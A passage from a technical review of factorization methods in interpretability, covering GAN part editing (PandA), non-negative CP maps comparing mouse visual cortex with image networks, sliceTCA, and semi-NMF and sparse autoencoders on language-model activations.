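The entry 0.48 is positive, so positions 1 and 2 belong to the same part. The square roots of the diagonal entries give the values 0.6, 0.8 and 1, leaving only the order of the parts undetermined.

The data must still determine PPᵀ. They do if the fit is exact and the activations vary over positions in as many independent ways as there are parts, because PPᵀ is then the projection onto a known space. If the fit is only approximate, the fitting error may have several minima with different parts.

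L also favors orthonormality without requiring it, and some data make it impossible. For example, if the activations at three positions are always mixtures of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), an exact orthonormal fit with two parts would need two perpendicular non-negative vectors that are also such mixtures, and there are none.

Rotations can return when parts overlap. For example, if one part is a face, (1, 1), and another is an eye inside it, (0, 1), the parts (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 1.4) are also non-negative and have the same PPᵀ. A small rotation of two parts is always possible if one is positive wherever the other is, the same nested pattern that broke uniqueness in non-negative CP. An analyst can check the fitted supports for this pattern and measure how far PᵀP is from the identity matrix. Oldfield and colleagues made the corresponding check for A and found an average deviation of 0.0008 in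 one case. However, appearances can still rotate even when they are orthonormal.

They also report that the parts hardly depend on the random starting values, as one would expect if the supports are nearly disjoint. The analyst must still choose the number of parts. With only a few, the parts cover whole faces, while with more, eyebrows and teeth become separate parts.

### Editing as a test

To edit image i, Oldfield and colleagues add appearance j at part k to the feature maps and let the remaining layers produce a new picture:

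Z_i + α · a_j p_kᵀ

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and p_k is the part scaled to a standard size. The experiments used ProgressiveGAN, BigGAN and three versions of StyleGAN. In all five generators, the method often found an appearance that looked like background. Adding it over an object replaced the object with a plausible background for that picture.

Oldfield and colleagues found this surprising because the five generators have very different designs. But the singular value decomposition used as the starting point puts the strongest patterns first, and background fills much of many pictures. These two facts may explain the common finding as much as any similarity between the generators does.

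They measured localization only on faces, with one StyleGAN generator and eight parts. For 10,000 images per edit, they divided the size of the change outside the intended region by the size of the change inside it, so lower values are better. The methods they compared against mostly edit the numbers that control a whole image.

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile | Fitting time (minutes) |
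|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 | 177 |
| LowRankGAN | 1.78 | 5.07 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 324 |
| ReSeFa | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.69 | 1.87 | 348 |

PandA had the lowest ratio for every edit. A ratio near 1 means that the total change outside the region was about as large as the change inside it, but the outside is much bigger, so a typical pixel there changed less. If the eyes fill 5% of the picture, a ratio of 1 means that a typical pixel outside them changed just under a quarter as much as one inside. In six further edits, such as darker eyebrows or a glance to the left, PandA's ratios ranged from 0.41 to 0.80, compared with 1.50 to 2.52 for StyleSpace. On a standard measure of image quality, PandA's edited faces were about as good as those from the other methods.

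An edit that changes mainly the intended region is better evidence that a factor is meaningful than a tidy heat map is. A heat map only displays the fitted coefficients, and almost any factorization will group the pixels of a uniform sky, whether or not later layers treat them as a unit. The result of an edit depends on those later layers, which the fit did not use. After passing through them, the added pattern could have had no effect, spread over the whole face or turned into noise.

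But much of the localization would occur with any appearance, because the formula adds the pattern only at the positions in the part, and each position mainly affects its own patch of the picture. A random pattern over channels, added at the eyes, might also change the eyes more than the chin. The edit doesn't depend on the exact part either. Oldfield and colleagues cut the "eyes" part in half by hand and enlarged just one eye. That is useful for editing, but it shows that a region edited by hand works as well as one the method found. A fair control would apply random appearances at fitted parts and fitted appearances at arbitrary regions of the same size.

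The edited picture gives stronger evidence about the appearance. If the eyes get larger and still look realistic, that direction in the channels affects eye size through the rest of the generator. The direction need not be one of the generator's own building blocks, because sums and differences of appearances are also directions with effects, and L does not single out the chosen set. Showing that an appearance is special would require comparing it with rotated alternatives, for example by testing whether it changes one property of the picture while they change several.

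The parts also leave out the connection between an object and its shadow. When an edit removes a tree, the tree's shadow remains elsewhere in the picture, which Oldfield and colleagues list as a limitation. In a photograph, the same tree produces both, but the model allows an edit to change one without the other.

### Work since 2023

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues followed PandA with a longer journal paper, *Bilinear Models of Parts and Appearances in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024). Work on classifiers has mostly continued to factor matrices rather than tensors. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies PCA and NMF to convolutional networks and sets negative activations to zero before the NMF. This lets the method work on networks without ReLU, but it discards any information in the negative values. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents CRAFT again and keeps its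 assumption that activations are never negative.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues had already described k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as versions of the same factorization with different constraints. Sparse autoencoders have since become a common choice for large vision models too, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) explicitly aims to make their components stable. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) extend the semi-non-negative approach to language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, applying it to a matrix of activations.

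## The same factorization on brains and networks, 2016 to 2026

Neuroscientists have found a use for non-negative CP that does not require naming the components. They treat the components as coordinates for the units and ask whether the units form separate groups or a continuum. The same analysis works on brains and artificial networks, so researchers can also use it to compare the two.

### A map of units

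Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024), in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, compared the mouse retina, the primary visual cortex (V1) and several image networks in this way. Their stimuli were gratings (striped patterns) of two widths and fields of dots or short lines, either lighter or darker than the background. All six patterns drifted in eight directions. The method has four steps:

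1. Join each unit's responses to the eight directions of a pattern end to end. This gives an array of unit by pattern by response, in which the last mode contains both direction and time.
2. Fit a non-negative CP model with R components.
3. Take each unit's strengths in the R components as the coordinates of a point.
4. Link units with similar coordinates and draw them as a diffusion map, which places two units close together if many short chains of links connect them.

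Dyballa and colleagues first tried this on a simulated circuit in which each neuron prefers one orientation and neurons with similar preferences excite one another. The resulting map was a ring, as expected, even though the fit used only the neurons' responses.

The components were less informative. There were eight because the simulation used eight directions, so R reflected the experimenters' choice of stimuli. All neurons had the same time course, so Kruskal's condition failed and any uniqueness had to come from zeros in the factors. But the ring does not depend on unique factors, because replacing the coordinates with invertible mixtures of them would stretch or shear it without breaking it. A map of units can therefore be right even when the individual components have no particular meaning.

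For the recordings, Dyballa and colleagues changed the second step so that a neuron's preferred direction no longer mattered. Suppose there are four directions, and one neuron responds only to the first, (1, 0, 0, 0), and another only to the second, (0, 1, 0, 0). Ordinary CP needs two components for them. The permuted version can shift the directions in a circle, so both neurons fit the same component. The uniqueness theorems for CP apply only once the shifts are fixed, because a different set of shifts produces a different array.

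### Retina, cortex and image classifiers

The map of 1,149 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, showed separate clusters. Mice have about 40 types of ganglion cell, and the receptive fields of each type, the patches of the scene its cells respond to, tile the retina in a mosaic. Dyballa and colleagues located the receptive fields with a flickering checkerboard, which they did not use in the fit. In several clusters, the receptive fields of cells from the same retina formed a mosaic. These mosaics provide an independent check, like the reference measurements chemists use, but they confirm groups of cells rather than individual components.

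The 640 neurons from V1 formed a continuum in which preferences changed gradually. Only 35% of them were tuned to orientation and responded mainly to wide gratings, and these formed a ring like the simulated one when Dyballa and colleagues undid their direction shifts. Neurons from different cortical layers, and neurons with different spike shapes, were concentrated in different regions of the map, although the fit used neither property.

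The continuum also appeared in another laboratory's recordings with different stimuli. Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026), in *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, mapped V1 and five higher visual areas from their responses to gratings alone. All six maps were continuous in the descriptive sense that they had no clearly separated clusters.

The maps also reflected responses to photographs of natural scenes, which the fit had not used. In each area, neurons that responded more to natural scenes than to gratings tended to lie on one side of the map. They also tended to prefer very wide or very narrow stripes, while neurons that preferred intermediate stripes responded more to gratings. In five of the six areas, this relationship was stronger than chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the responses to natural scenes among neurons.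 The relationship could have failed to appear, so it is better evidence than the maps' smoothness that they capture something real.

Dyballa and colleagues mapped 2,000 units from a late stage of the image classifier ResNet50 and also analysed the classifier VGG16. The units were even more clustered than the retina's cells, and most clusters corresponded to a single channel, or feature map. Two networks that other researchers had proposed as models of mouse vision also showed concentrations of units from the same channel, with sparser regions between them. Dyballa and colleagues concluded that these networks do not encode visual features as V1 does.

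### A network trained to predict mouse vision

*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a network that Eric Wang and colleagues trained to predict the activity of neurons in mouse visual cortex from video. A network trained on neural activity might be expected to resemble the brain more closely. Its encoder has ten convolutional layers and feeds a recurrent stage. A readout stage then combines the recurrent stage's features to predict the activity of each recorded neuron.

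Bertram and colleagues sampled 40 channels from a layer and 50 units from each channel, favouring active channels and units. Each array had 2,000 units, 6 patterns and 296 response values (37 time steps for each of the eight directions). They fitted each candidate R from 50 random starts, chose R from the changes in explained variance and used the fit with the lowest error for the map.

| Stage | R | Error of the fit | Map of units |
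|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 1 | 8 | 37.1% | mostly grouped by channel, with one non-selective group |
| Encoder, layer 8 | 11 | 23.5% | channels more mixed, with one non-selective group |
| Recurrent | 9 | 15.7% | varied preferences, some grouping by channel |
| Readout | 17 | 13.8% | separate clusters, almost all from single channels |
| Output | 14 | 9.3% | continuous |

The maps hardly changed with small changes in R, which is reassuring, but neither this stability nor the low error of the best run shows that the 50 runs found the same factors. Bertram and colleagues do not need the factors to be the same, because they interpret groups of units. The readout results also show that the number of components can reveal little about the groups. The sample came from 40 channels, and the fit had 17 components, so a cluster may be a combination of several components.

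The network's output layer had a continuous map like V1's, but the timing of its responses differed. Its units often responded only briefly, unlike the neurons in V1.

The non-selective units in the encoder responded strongly to every pattern and direction throughout the trial. Bertram and colleagues found no counterpart in the retina. V1 does contain neurons with low selectivity, but they are inhibitory and blend into the rest of the map instead of forming a separate group.

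In *Manifolds and Modules*, an earlier version of the study, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) traced these units to padding. A convolutional filter at the edge of an image needs values from beyond the edge, so the network fills them in. This padding produced artificial activity at the edges of the channels, which spread inwards through later layers. When Bertram and colleagues sampled only from the centres of the channels, the non-selective group disappeared.

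They kept these units in the main analysis because padding is part of how the network normally works. That is reasonable for describing the network, but the group reflects how the network treats image borders rather than a visual feature it learned. As with scattered light in chemistry, interpreting the group required knowledge of the mechanism, which the factorization could not have supplied.

### Shared weights and clusters

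Convolution explains at least part of the clustering in the networks, because all units in a channel share a filter. The researchers chose patterns that look statistically the same everywhere, so that the position of a neuron's receptive field would not matter. Two units from the same channel should therefore respond alike except in their timing.

If the responses of 40 channels were spread evenly along a continuum and we sampled 50 near-copies of each, the map would show 40 clumps even though the channels formed no groups. Bertram and colleagues got similar maps with random sampling and with larger samples, but these samples still contained 50 or 100 units per channel. Sampling one unit from each of many channels would test whether training had produced clusters beyond those that the architecture guarantees.

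Shared weights do not fully explain the readout's clusters, because the encoder and the recurrent stage also use convolution, yet their channels mix more than the readout's. The earlier version of the study attributes the clusters to an interpolation step that produces many features with little variation within each. The output units, however, are consistent with the shared-weights explanation, since they do not share their readout weights and their map is continuous.

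The stimuli also affect whether the map is continuous or clustered. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) mapped 800 units from a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, with 25 positions from each of 32 channels. The map was continuous, which shows that shared weights need not produce clusters. Units that share a filter can still receive different strokes, because a digit looks different near the top of the image than near the centre. The network and its training also differed from those in the mouse studies, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the stimuli.

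The clusters in image networks are still a useful check on the method, because the map recovered the channel labels even though the fit did not include them. They are weaker evidence that the networks learned a different way of organizing visual features.

### Smoothing, normalizing and negative values

Bertram and colleagues smoothed the responses before the fit, which may have made units from the same channel look more alike. They averaged each response over time with a bell-shaped weighting whose standard deviation was three time steps. The network processes 30 frames per second, so this is 100 milliseconds. If a unit's response rises and falls four times a second, the rate at which the original gratings drifted, smoothing reduces this fluctuation to

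exp(−2π² × 0.1² × 4²) ≈ 0.04

or 4% of its original size. The critique of May 2026 gives the same setting of three time steps for the brain recordings, but there each step lasts only about 7.5 milliseconds. The same calculation then leaves about 85% of the fluctuation.

Two units that respond to the same stripes at different moments differ mainly in the timing of this fluctuation. The smoothing would therefore remove most of the difference between them in the network but little of it in the brain. Some of the extra clustering in the network may come from smoothing both datasets over the same number of time steps, even though the steps differ in length. Repeating the analysis with the same smoothing width in milliseconds would show how much.

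Normalizing can also turn a continuum into a cluster. If many units respond with the same pattern but at different strengths, they lie along a line from the origin before normalization. Dividing each unit's responses by its maximum moves them all to one point. Bertram and colleagues then rescaled the responses by each unit's relative activity, which restores some of the spread. The brain recordings went through the same procedure, so the procedure cannot explain the whole difference between brains and networks. Normalization also changes the components, because weak units have more influence on a least-squares fit once their responses are larger.

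Negative activations are a further difficulty, because a non-negative fit can get no closer to a negative entry than zero. The mouse-vision network can produce them both in its encoder, which uses GELU, and in its later stages, which use tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. The preparation steps in the January study do not address negative values. In the May critique, Bertram and colleagues subtracted each array's lowest value from all its entries.

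That subtraction adds the same constant to every entry, which is a rank-one component. If the lowest value is −1, an activation of 0 becomes 1, so the zeros that could have made a non-negative decomposition unique are gone. The relative error also falls, although the fit describes the network no better. Suppose the original activations have a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.04, and a fit has a mean squared error of 0.01. The relative squared error is 25%. Adding 1 to every entry raises the mean square of the data to 1.04, so the same absolute error is now only about 1% of the total.

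The coordinates can also exaggerate differences between units. Suppose two components have almost the same combined pattern over stimuli and time, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. One unit has a strength of 1 in the first component only, and another has a strength of 1 in the second only. Their coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 1.41 apart, but their fitted responses are only 0.45 apart. This can happen when R is too large and two components share one real pattern. An analyst can avoid the problem by computing distances from the fitted responses instead.

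For brain data, at least, the main contrast between retina and V1 holds when R, the number of components, changes. In the critique, Bertram and colleagues repeated the analysis with 10, 15 and 20 components and with 50%, 75% and 100% of the neurons, and the retina stayed clustered while V1 stayed continuous. This resembles the split-half checks used in chemistry, but it compares the shapes of the maps, not the factors.

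### Two networks with the same similarity scores

The critique uses these maps to challenge common ways of comparing networks and brains. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how differently each of two populations responds to every pair of stimuli, then correlates the two sets of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares populations by their overall responses to shared stimuli. Neither score shows how those responses are distributed across individual units.

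Bertram and colleagues trained 20 digit classifiers normally and 20 with an additional penalty. The penalty pulled together units that preferred the same digit and pushed apart units that preferred different ones. Scored against the normally trained networks, the two groups compare as follows:

| Measure | Normal training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
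| Similarity of the maps of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which matches two clouds of points by the distances within each cloud, is used to measure how similar the maps are. The maps differed significantly between the groups, but RSA and CKA did not. In both groups, the networks classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

This is possible because both scores, like the image similarities that Saini and Papalexakis used as a stability test, stay the same when a rotation mixes the units' activations. A map of units changes under such a rotation, so it can detect differences that RSA misses.

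Bertram and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the maps. In networks trained with the penalty, units that preferred the same digit had stronger connections with one another, and the units behind the network's decisions overlapped less between digits. Accuracy on heavily blurred digits averaged 28.2% with the penalty and 31.8% with normal training, but this difference was statistically significant only when averaged over several levels of blur. The penalty also made units more selective, and Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from the change in the map.

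The experiment is a useful test of the map because the researchers created the difference it was supposed to find. It is a weaker test of CP. The array for the digit network has 800 units, 10 digits and 50 randomly chosen images of each digit. The standard procedure uses the image number as the third mode, in place of direction and time. But the seventh picture of a 3 has no particular relation to the seventh picture of an 8, so this repeats the mistake of matching "Sample 1" from two unrelated series. If the images are in random order, any regular pattern along the third mode should be nearly constant, so the components have almost parallel factors there and the mode does little to make them unique.

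Bertram and colleagues extended the method to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. They treated each number at each patch position as a unit, which gave 151,296 candidates, and kept the 2,000 with the highest activations. For the time axis, they used a sequence of video frames or, in a related network, the successive layers. They made no claims about how the units of these transformers are organized. The experiment shows that one can build the array, but it does not establish that a CP model suits its modes.

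### When the simplest mode differs

The fits to the mouse-vision network left errors of 9% to 37%. Each CP component has a fixed pattern across units, which does not suit activity that moves from unit to unit. Suppose ten units fire one after another, each at its own time step, and the whole sequence is stronger for some stimuli than for others. The unit-by-time table has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is ten and CP needs ten components for this single sequence. With a non-negativity constraint, these components are unique, one for each unit, but they do not correspond to ten separate causes.

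Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles of Areas M1 and V1*, had already found that brain areas differ in which mode is simplest. Their arrays were neuron by condition by time, where a condition is a stimulus or a type of movement. To find which mode was simpler, they approximated each array with a small number of patterns across neurons, then with the same number of patterns across conditions, and compared the errors.

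All their recordings from V1 were simplest along the neuron mode, while all those from the primary motor cortex (M1) were simplest along the condition mode. Two linear models suggest why. If neurons only respond to outside signals, their activity at time t in condition c is

x(t, c) = B u(t, c)

where u holds the signals and B the neurons' weights. With two signals, two patterns across neurons are enough, however the signals vary. If the neurons instead drive one another, each state produces the next:

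x(t + 1, c) = A x(t, c), so x(t, c) = Aᵗ x(0, c)

Suppose the starting states in all conditions are mixtures of two states, p₁ and p₂, with amounts g₁(c) and g₂(c). Then

x(t, c) = (Aᵗ p₁) g₁(c) + (Aᵗ p₂) g₂(c)

Two patterns across conditions are enough, even if the activity passes through many patterns across neurons. The sequence of ten units is an example with one starting state.

Among existing models of motor cortex, only those with such internal dynamics reproduced the result for M1. This rules out the other models tested, but it does not prove that M1 generates its own activity, because an outside signal that varied between conditions in only a few ways would also make the condition mode simple.

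### Components with a full slice

Slice tensor component analysis (sliceTCA), the method of Pellegrino and colleagues mentioned earlier, allows all these kinds of structure in the same array. Each of its components is a vector for one mode multiplied by a full table for the other two. For unit i, trial j and time k, the model is

x_ijk ≈ Σ_r a_ir · F_jk,r + Σ_s b_js · G_ik,s + Σ_q c_kq · H_ij,q

Each component in the first sum has a fixed pattern across units and a time course that can differ on every trial. Each component in the second has a fixed unit-by-time table, scaled by one number per trial, so one component can describe the whole sequence of ten units. Each component in the third has a fixed time course and a unit pattern that can change from trial to trial. A CP component is the special case in which the table is itself a product of two vectors.

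This flexibility brings back the rotation ambiguity, because a model with only the first sum is a matrix factorization of the array with trials and times merged. There is also a second ambiguity between the sums. Take one component a_i · F_jk from the first and one component b_j · G_ik from the second. For any time course z,

a_i (F_jk + b_j z_k) + b_j (G_ik − a_i z_k) = a_i F_jk + b_j G_ik

The product a_i · b_j · z_k has moved from one component to the other without changing the fit. The fit therefore does not determine which sliceTCA component contains a pattern that a single CP component could describe.

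Pellegrino and colleagues deal with both ambiguities by using further criteria to choose among equally good fits. As with PCA, the result is then reproducible, but only because the criteria pick one of those fits. An analyst who wants to interpret a particular slice has to justify the criteria separately.

They tested the method on three datasets, including recordings from monkeys making reaching movements and from several brain regions in mice. It captured more task-related activity with fewer components than earlier methods. The fit did not use the task variables, so their relation to the components is evidence independent of the fit. Comparing the number of components is less fair because the components differ in size. With 100 units, 200 trials and 50 time steps, a CP component has 350 numbers, while a component made of a vector over units and a full trial-by-time table has 10,100. A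 fairer comparison would also consider how well each model predicts entries left out of the fit.

For trained networks, sliceTCA could help determine whether CP components are worth interpreting. If a few slices predict held-out activations much better than many CP components do, the fixed-pattern assumption is probably wrong for that layer. But the slices would then need their own tests, because they are too flexible to have the uniqueness that made CP attractive.

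### Low rank produced by training

Training can create an array with few components. Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, stacked a recurrent network's weight matrices over training into an array indexed by receiving unit, sending unit and training step. They fitted recurrent networks of different ranks to recordings of neurons during a motor learning task and found that the inferred weights had low tensor rank, as did those of a network they trained on the same task. They also proved limits on the rank that gradient descent can produce when the task has few dimensions.

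The basic mechanism follows from the training rule. Each update changes the weights by a sum of products e hᵀ, where h is the activity of the sending units and e is the error signal for the receiving units. Suppose that throughout training all activities lie in one fixed space of two dimensions and all error signals lie in another. Let the columns of V and U span these spaces. The total change in the weights up to step p is then

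W_p − W_0 = U S_p Vᵀ

where S_p is a 2 × 2 matrix. Only S_p changes during training. It has four entries, so four rank-one components are enough for the whole history of changes, whether the network has 100 units or 10,000.

This explains why the rank is low, and researchers can check this independently of the fit by measuring the dimensions of the activities and error signals. The explanation does not determine particular components, because U and V are the factors of a Tucker decomposition, which are not unique. A CP decomposition of the same changes may be unique if its components develop differently during training, but the limit on rank does not make each component a separate mechanism.

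The result also concerns weights, not activations. Low-rank weights produce low-rank weighted sums, but the ReLU or tanh that follows can raise the rank, as with the thresholded unit.

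## Language models and the missing third mode, 2021 to 2026

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer. Most of these activations can be negative, so a non-negative fit cannot reproduce them. Position in the text cannot serve as a mode, because token 5 of one prompt does not correspond to token 5 of another. Most researchers therefore join the tokens of all prompts into one list and factorize a unit-by-token matrix.

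In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a form of NMF to token vectors from several layers and used the factors mainly for linguistic analysis, according to *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2021 work as a sign that representations in language models may span several layers.

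### Neuron groups in feed-forward layers

Shafran, Geiger and Geva study the neurons of feed-forward layers in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. For each token, a language model keeps a vector of fixed length, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. In a feed-forward layer, neuron i contributes its activation a_i times a fixed output vector v_i.

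Let A be the matrix of neuron by token. The method looks for

A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern over neurons whose entries can be positive or negative. The matching row of Y gives the feature's strength at every token. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum of the vectors v_i, each feature also has a direction in the residual stream, Σ_i z_i v_i. Researchers can add this direction while the model runs and see how the generated text changes.

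The fit starts from random values and repeats three steps:

1. Hold Y fixed and solve for Z by least squares.
2. Hold Z fixed and multiply each entry of Y by a non-negative ratio that reduces the error.
3. In each column of Z, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

Each feature keeps about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B, or about 1%. For the much smaller GPT-2 Small, Shafran and colleagues kept 5%. The text was 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. The number of features ranged from 100 to 400.

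With 100 features of 143 neurons each, Z has slightly fewer nonzero entries than the layer has neurons. If the neurons in each feature were chosen at random, about 37% of the layer's neurons would belong to no feature, and the fit would set their activations to zero for every token. The fit therefore describes selected groups of neurons and leaves out much of the layer.

Shafran and colleagues tested the features by having GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the tokens where it was strongest, then write five new sentences that matched the description and five that did not. In most layers, more than 75% of features resembled the activations for the matching sentences more closely than those for the other sentences. This is a fair test of the descriptions because the sentences were new.

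### Steering results

A second test measured the effect of each feature on the model's writing. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the opening "I think that" and amplified one feature at a time. They sampled eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and two signs, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two at the best combination of strength and sign.

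The table gives the average score for 100 features in five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with three ways of choosing the starting values and with a looser sparsity limit.

| Layer | Random start, 1% | Singular-value start, 1% | K-means start, 1% | Random start, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
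| 31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

These averages are low on a scale that ends at 2, and scores vary greatly between features. Still, Shafran and colleagues report that their features steered better than those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most common tool for this purpose, in every layer they tested. The features also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on unrelated sentences from the average on sentences about a concept.

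Shafran and colleagues compared the factorization with two sets of SAEs, and neither comparison is quite even. They trained 252 SAEs on the same 200 sentences, with the same number of features (100), and selected the best checkpoints, but they found training at this size unstable, and many features never became active. They also drew 100 features at random from the public SAE collections Llama Scope and Gemma Scope. Those SAEs have to cover all kinds of text, whereas the factorization was fitted only to sentences written to illustrate a few clear concepts. The results give good reason to use factorization when data are scarce.

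In the later layers, the descriptions came from the tokens that a feature's direction promotes most strongly. The steering test then added the same direction and checked whether the generated text matched the description. Because both steps use the same direction, the test favors a match, but it does so equally for every method.

The most informative experiment amplified the neuron groups in GPT-2 Large. The features for the seven days of the week shared many neurons, and each also had some of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 logits (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities). Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 logits and lowered the others, except that Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday's score and Saturday's also raised Sunday's. Since the fit did not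 use the model's output, these results are evidence that the groups matter to later computation.

Shafran and colleagues factorized Z again to merge narrow features into broader ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, broad features also promoted 46% of the tokens that their narrow features promoted, compared with 5% for unrelated features. Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the layer and is not an artefact of the method. But the second factorization builds each narrow feature from the broad ones, so a narrow feature and its broad feature point in similar directions by construction and should promote similar tokens. A stricter baseline would use other averages of equally similar features.

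### Why one signed factor leaves the answer open

Without the sparsity limit, this factorization is never unique if it has two or more features. Let Q be an invertible matrix with no negative entries. Then

ZY = (ZQ⁻¹)(QY)

QY has no negative entries, and the entries of ZQ⁻¹ may have any sign, so the right-hand side is another valid solution. For two features, let Q have the rows (1, t) and (0, 1) with t > 0. The strengths y₁ and y₂ become y₁ + t·y₂ and y₂, while the features z₁ and z₂ become z₁ and z₂ − t·z₁. In ordinary NMF, zeros in z₂ can block this change because the subtraction would make an entry negative, but here the features are allowed to have negative entries.

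The sparsity limit does rule out many of these alternatives. Subtracting one feature from another usually leaves more neurons than the limit allows. But the features for weekdays share neurons, and then the subtraction can cancel as many entries as it adds. Suppose one neuron responds to any weekday, one only to Monday and one only to Tuesday. Two factorizations fit exactly:

| Feature over the three neurons | Strength on "Monday" | Strength on "Tuesday" |
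|---|---|---|
| First fit: (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| First fit: (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Second fit: (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second fit: (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

All four features use two neurons, so a limit of two neurons per feature allows both fits. The first fit has a feature for each day. The second has one feature for both days, which looks like Monday's, and another that changes Monday into Tuesday. Steering may not distinguish the two fits, since adding (0, −1, 1) would probably also make the model write about Tuesday.

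The three starting methods in the steering table have similar average scores, but this does not settle the matter either, because different sets of features can have the same average. The comparison of sparsity limits is more useful. The 1% limit gave better steering than the 10% limit in all five layers, which gives it some support that does not come from the fit itself. Shafran and colleagues also call 1% the best setting for detecting concepts, but the 10% limit had the higher average on that task in four of six layers.

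### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A factorization with 100 features describes only a small part of what a language model can represent. Single neurons are no better as units of analysis because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them non-perpendicular directions.

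Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the dot product of the activation vector with each direction is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two, so a ReLU can recover the correct strengths by setting the negative values to zero. When two features are active together with strength 1, the dot product for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

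Sparse autoencoders use this assumption to look for the features. For an activation vector x, an SAE computes

z = S(ReLU(Eᵀx + b)) and x ≈ Dz + c

The entries of z are the latents, and S is a rule that keeps only a few of them active. The columns of D are the feature directions, E is a matrix of weights, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts D, E, b and c to reproduce x as closely as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

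Apart from the constants, an SAE is a semi-non-negative factorization, because the latents cannot be negative but the directions can have entries of either sign. It has many more features than units, and any uniqueness has to come from sparsity.

Suppose first that we know D and that each token has at most k active latents. If two different sets of latent values gave the same activation, their difference would give a combination of at most 2k columns of D that adds up to zero. The latents are therefore unique if every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, that is, if D has a Kruskal rank of at least 2k. With 64 active latents, every set of 128 columns would have to be independent, which is possible in GPT-2 Small because its residual stream has 768 dimensions.

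In practice D is unknown too, and finding it uniquely also requires enough tokens with suitable combinations of active features.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong features. Suppose one feature stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The activation for "lion" is then the sum of both directions. An SAE can reproduce this sum with a single latent if the "lion" latent's direction includes the L direction. The L latent then stays off at "lion", although the word starts with L. This solution has the same error with one fewer active latent, so it has a lower sparsity penalty. Researchers call this feature absorption. It depends on nested supports, which also undermine non-negative CP. The supports are nested here because "lion" never occurs without its first letter.

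### Features that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find the same features every time. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

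Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the columns of E and once using the columns of D. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of latents were shared. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so some shared latents may still differ noticeably.

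For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the proportion was 30%. Training more SAEs did not reveal a complete common set. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The nearest feature in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10. So a feature can have a clear description even if another run does not produce it.

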